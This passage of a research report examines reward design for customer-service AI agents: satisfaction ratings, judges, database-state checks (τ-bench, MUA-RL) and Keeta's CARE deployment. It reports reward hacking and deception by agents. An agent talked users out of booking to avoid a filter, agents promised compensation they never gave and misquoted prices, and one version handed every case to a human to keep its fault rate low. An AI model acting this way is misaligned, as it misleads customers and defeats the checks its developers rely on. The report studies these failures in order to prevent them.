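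Williams and colleagues saw this kind of shift when their filter stopped false claims of success and the agent began talking users out of booking. A gate has an advantage over a filter, because a detected violation gets a low score instead of just dropping out of the data. Yu's banking, travel and office tasks suggest that this matters:

| Training data | Attempts with a violation |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.2% |
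| Successful attempts | 30.8% |
| Successful attempts without violations | 28.8% |
| The same, contrasted with violations | 10.3% |

Filtering out violations added little, partly because most successful attempts already followed the rules. With satisfaction ratings, more of the best-scoring dialogues might break the rules, so filtering could matter more. GRPO with a gate is closer to the last row, as long as some attempt in the group follows the rules and earns a reward.

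A judge that catches every violation can still provide a poor training signal. Li and Shi had a small model judge its own rule-breaking in a simulated consumer-service task. It caught every violation and had a false-alarm rate of about 6%. After training with these judgments, the model committed 0.94 violations per attempt, compared with 0.38 after training with a fixed program as the judge. Li and Shi attribute the difference to the false alarms, but each method had only three runs, and the results with the program varied widely.

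A judge may also miss violations that show only across several turns. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language-model judges for transaction agents in production, distinguishes faults within one turn from those that depend on what happened earlier. If a judge caught only one violation in five, as in the title, a hard gate would still give the blender refund an average reward of 0.8.

Developers should therefore test the judge on each kind of violation, and repeat the test as the agent changes. *CompliBench* (2026) offers a way to do this for contact-centre dialogues, by asking judges which guideline applies to each turn and whether the agent broke it. One of its measures covers only turns that contain a violation. A judge that flagged every turn would get a perfect score on that measure, so developers need to test the false-alarm rate separately.

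Checks can also continue after training. T-Tech's assessors kept reviewing live conversations and found errors in 12.1% of 13,615 consultations. Yu left the policy program running to block forbidden actions. Training cut the share of attempts in which it blocked an action from 39.2% to 8.8%.

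## What is gained and lost by dropping satisfaction from the reward?

Developers can also set the weight on satisfaction to zero and reward the agent only for leaving the business's records in the correct state and telling the customer the required facts. In the break-even condition, a better rating then adds nothing to the reward, so conceding can never earn more than refusing, even with a customer who accepts only a refund.

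### How τ-bench checks the outcome

The design comes from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, who used it to test agents, not to train them. Their benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and scores each one as follows:

1. A person writes instructions for the simulated customer and lists the changes the agent should make to the database. The instructions must allow only one correct result.
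2. The agent talks to the customer and calls tools that read or change the database.
3. When the customer ends the conversation, a program compares the final database with the one the listed changes would produce. The action score is 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise.
4. The program searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed. The output score is 1 if they are all there and 0 otherwise.
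5. The reward is the action score times the output score.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The agent succeeds if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64".

In other tasks, the agent has to refuse. The airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, for business class tickets, or when it cancelled the flight. Other passengers can cancel only if they have travel insurance and their reason is health or weather. In an invented example, a customer who booked an economy ticket three days ago without insurance wants to cancel because their plans changed. The agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged.

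The cancellation tool doesn't check the airline's rules, so the agent can give in. The tool then cancels the booking and the customer gets a refund, but the database no longer matches the target:

r = 0 × 1 = 0

The customer might rate this conversation 5 and a refusal 2, but the reward doesn't include either rating. The refusal gets a reward of 1. In a GRPO group with three refusals and one refund, the refund gets an advantage of −1.73 and each refusal gets +0.58, whatever the customer's persona. The agent would also score zero if it consoled this customer with a $100 travel certificate, which the airline reserves for other passengers.

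### Correct records and broken rules

An agent can break the rules and still leave the database in the correct state. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that processes a return without first asking the customer to confirm it.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reviews 63 airline dialogues in which the model Mistral-Large-3 earned full marks but a language-model judge had flagged a violation, and confirms the violation in 60 of them. In one, the agent offered a $100 certificate to a customer who wasn't entitled to it. The database was correct at the end, so the agent presumably never sent the certificate it had offered. In others, it quoted a total of $282 when the tool results implied $542, or said that insurance would cover a missed meeting. In one of the three false alarms, the judge had read an explicit refusal as an approval.

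In a refusal task, a false promise therefore earns the same reward as an honest refusal. Dropping satisfaction removes the extra reward for the promise but adds no penalty for it. The promised refund for the puttu meal would probably pass such a check, because the agent issued nothing.

The final state also reflects rule-keeping better in some businesses than in others. When Yao and colleagues removed the written policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% in the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% in retail. Success in most retail tasks evidently depends more on common sense than on knowing the rules.

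*NOMOS* (2026) provides similar evidence. It turns written policies into programs that block forbidden tool calls. In the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, blocking these calls made agents more likely to solve the same task several times in a row, but it made no significant difference in the retail tasks. Without blocking, forbidden cancellations and changes caused airline tasks to fail, so a reward based on the final state would discourage them.

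### Training on the final state alone

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, used this test as a training reward. They first taught Qwen3 models to imitate about 2,000 synthetic dialogues, then trained the models with GRPO on all 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-4o as the customer and eight attempts per task. The reward was 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise.

They dropped the check for required facts because it seemed to get in the way of learning to use the tools. An agent could therefore earn the full reward if it returned the water bottle but never told the customer the two amounts.

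The table shows success rates on τ²-bench after imitation and after reinforcement learning.

| Model size | Retail | Airline | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 31.4% → 49.8% | 16.0% → 19.0% | 9.0% → 21.8% |
| 14B | 53.7% → 66.0% | 24.0% → 38.0% | 23.5% → 33.4% |
| 32B | 58.2% → 67.3% | 31.1% → 45.4% | 19.3% → 28.3% |

The retail and airline tests cover the same businesses as the training tasks, with revised rules and tools. Telecoms was new to the agents, but imitation training had made them worse at it, so much of their gain there made up for that loss. The trained agents scored only about 3 points higher on telecoms than the original Qwen3 models.

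Zhao and colleagues don't report how often their agents broke the rules. Their success rates count forbidden database changes as failures, but don't separate them from other errors. When Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed retail dialogues by GPT-4o, only a quarter of the failures came from wrong decisions, such as overlooking a rule. More than half came from wrong details, such as choosing the wrong lamp for an exchange. Higher success rates could therefore come mostly from getting more details right. The airline results are the best indirect evidence of better rule-following, because success there depends more on the policy.

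Two other changes during training are hard to interpret. The agents transferred fewer customers to human staff, which could mean that they solved more cases or kept cases they should have passed on. The largest model's wording also became less varied. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relied more on tools, but customers might find the replies formulaic.

*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) also trains agents with simulated customers and a task reward, but it focuses on customers who leave out details. The closest measurement of violations is Yu's, in which training on successful attempts alone reduced them only slightly. However, the pressure in Yu's banking tasks came from planted text, not from an insistent customer. No 2026 study found for this report both trains agents as MUA-RL does and counts the rules they break under customer pressure.

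### Scoring actions and manners separately

*CARE*, a 2026 report by Jiang, Lei and colleagues, describes a service agent at Keeta, Meituan's food-delivery service in Hong Kong, Brazil and the Gulf. It shares only its name with the reward design in the previous section. Before a new version of the agent replaces the old one, it has to handle 559 simulated cases. It passes a case only if it meets three conditions:

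- It took the required steps, such as looking up an order before stating its status.
- It did nothing the policy forbids. Promising compensation that the policy doesn't allow and reporting an action that never happened both count as violations.
- It left the business's records in the required state.

This test catches false promises, which a database comparison misses, but only if the assessment recognizes them. Politeness and wording don't affect whether the agent passes. A separate inspection checks the same conversations for service quality, language and policy compliance, and counts how many conversations have a confirmed fault.

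The agent doesn't train on either score. An external model diagnoses faults in real conversations, and another writes a minimal correction for the agent's first wrong decision. The agent then learns to respond more like a copy of itself that has seen the diagnosis and the correction.

*CARE* gives several reasons for not training on satisfaction. Most customers never leave a rating, and the rest do so only at the end. Their ratings also reflect late couriers, bad food and the refund policy, none of which the agent can control. And real customers can't rate simulated decisions. A simulated customer can rate every simulated decision as it is made, but its ratings still mix the agent's performance with the policy. A Rigid Pursuit customer, for example, gives a low rating mainly because the policy forbids the refund.

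Satisfaction is still the main measure when the agent serves real customers. The next table compares each version with GPT-5.4, which handled other conversations in the same period. Satisfaction is the share of ratings that were 4 or 5 stars.

| Version | Simulated cases passed | Conversations with a fault | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 93.0% | 6.4% | −4.6 points |
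| First update | 93.1% | 4.4% | −8.0 points |
| Second update | 94.6% | 4.7% | −4.9 points |
| Third update | 95.3% | 4.5% | −3.1 points |
| Fourth update | 95.2% | 4.1% | +0.3 points |
| Fifth update | 94.1% | 2.0% | +1.7 points |

The last two differences in satisfaction are not statistically significant, so the agent roughly caught up with GPT-5.4 without training on any rating. The researchers didn't train a version on satisfaction for comparison, and they changed the software around the model between versions.

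After the first update, faults became less common but the satisfaction gap widened, which is why satisfaction is worth measuring separately, although the early periods had few ratings. In the last period, the agent was 5.9 points ahead of GPT-5.4 in conversations about food quality and 3.3 points behind in those about refunds and compensation. These figures also rest on few ratings, but an agent that refused correctly and explained itself badly would be expected to have problems with refunds.

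An agent can also achieve a low fault rate by avoiding the work. One experimental version handed the customer to a human in the first turn. It had faults in 1.9% of conversations, slightly fewer than the version Keeta deployed, but passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases.

### The case for keeping satisfaction

The clearest loss from dropping satisfaction is that the agent no longer learns to refuse well. If all four attempts in a group correctly refuse the blender refund, they all earn 1, whether curt or patient, and the agent learns nothing from the group. This happens in more groups as the agent gets better at keeping the rules.

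A reward based on the customer's mood can distinguish a curt refusal from a helpful one, as in Zhu and colleagues' late-refund scenario. In Meituan's food-delivery runs, satisfaction was also slightly higher when the reward included the rating.

An older study makes a stronger case for keeping satisfaction in the reward. *Blending Task Success and User Satisfaction* (Ultes and Maier, 2021) combined both measures in one reward, where earlier systems had mostly used one or the other. It also systematically examined which actions the trained systems had learned to choose. In more hostile environments, the combined reward raised satisfaction without reducing task success.

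The data came from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about tasks like finding a restaurant or booking a hotel. In these tasks, the customer and the operator want the same thing. If a customer asks for a cheap Italian restaurant, the system does its job by finding one, and no rule forbids it. The system can't please the customer by giving away something the operator wants to keep.

Such tasks therefore can't show whether rewarding satisfaction leads an agent to break rules. If a completed booking gets a task score of 1 and a rating of 0.75, and a failed one gets 0 and 0.25, adding the rating strengthens the incentive to complete the booking. In the blender example, granting the forbidden refund gets a task score of 0 and a rating of 1, while refusing it gets 1 and 0.25, so the rating works against the task score. Ultes and Maier would have needed tasks like the blender refund to test for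 concessions.

A state check also takes more preparation, because someone has to work out the correct final database for every task. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times to find ambiguous instructions. A satisfaction estimate doesn't need a correct final database, which was part of its appeal for Ultes.

For some agents, the final state is uninformative. T-Tech's referral agent in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* can't change any records, so all its dialogues would get the same reward from a state check. T-Tech instead checks the agent's statements against its sources.

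Some of the benefit of a satisfaction reward may be available without one. To prepare its first training examples, the Keeta team rewrote some of the agent's replies in logged conversations to sound more like human staff. A program kept every action and tool call the same, and the team excluded empty apologies and requests for good ratings from the human examples. This can teach a better tone without rewarding concessions, but the published results don't show how much it helped. Rewarding good conversation may be harder. In *Not Every User Says It All*, agents got a bonus of 0.1 for moves such as asking for missing information, but they made these moves too rarely to learn them from the bonus.

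### Measuring satisfaction without training on it

Keeta and T-Tech have tried the first compromise, which is to leave satisfaction out of training and measure it among real customers. These cases show that an agent can satisfy customers as well as an existing system does without being trained on satisfaction. Neither case includes a comparison with an agent trained on ratings, so they can't show how much satisfaction the developers gave up.

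Low ratings can also help developers find faults. At Keeta, a poor rating gives inspectors more reason to suspect a fault in a conversation, but they need other evidence to confirm it. They cleared one conversation in which a frustrated customer wanted a refund for a cancelled order. The agent asked the customer to select the order and never gave a refund status, which was correct because the system hadn't identified the order and the agent wasn't allowed to guess.

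Developers need to look at refusals separately when they interpret an average rating. Suppose 20% of a shop's customers ask for a forbidden refund. If the agent stops granting these refunds and these customers' ratings fall from 5 to 2, the average falls by 0.6 points, even though the agent is doing its job better. A developer who then picks the version with the highest average is again favoring agents that give in.

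### Satisfaction as a tie-breaker

The second compromise uses satisfaction only to choose between dialogues that kept the rules. One possible reward is

R = Y·(1 + εS)

where Y is 1 if the agent followed the rules and reached the correct outcome, and 0 otherwise. ε is a small number such as 0.1. Unlike a hard gate on the rating alone, this formula gives a correct refusal at least 1 point even if the customer gives it the lowest rating.

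This makes the reward much less sensitive to missed violations. In the blender case, an honest refusal rated 0.25 earns 1.025, and a false promise rated 0.925 earns 1.0925 if the judge misses it. For honest refusals to earn more on average, the judge has to catch only about 6% of false promises, compared with 73% under a hard gate.

GRPO removes most of that protection. In a group of three equal refusals and one undetected false promise, the promise gets an advantage of +1.73 however small ε is, so the judge again has to catch more than half of such promises. If developers subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the promise gets only +0.05 when the judge misses it and −0.77 when the judge catches it. But then the differences between good and bad refusals also have little influence, so the agent would learn tact slowly.

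*CARE* comes closest to proposing such a reward. It suggests that future training could add scores from a written list of criteria, as long as high scores can't make up for breaking a hard business rule. The researchers haven't tested this, and the scores wouldn't have to include satisfaction. A search of work up to November 2026 found no test of a satisfaction tie-breaker on service agents.

The closest experiment is Williams and colleagues' use of a filter in their booking task, where the agent learned to talk users out of booking. Requiring a completed booking would have caught this, but only with a working booking tool. When the agent should refuse a request, the correct outcome is often to change nothing, so a tie-breaker would still depend on a judge that can recognize a false promise.
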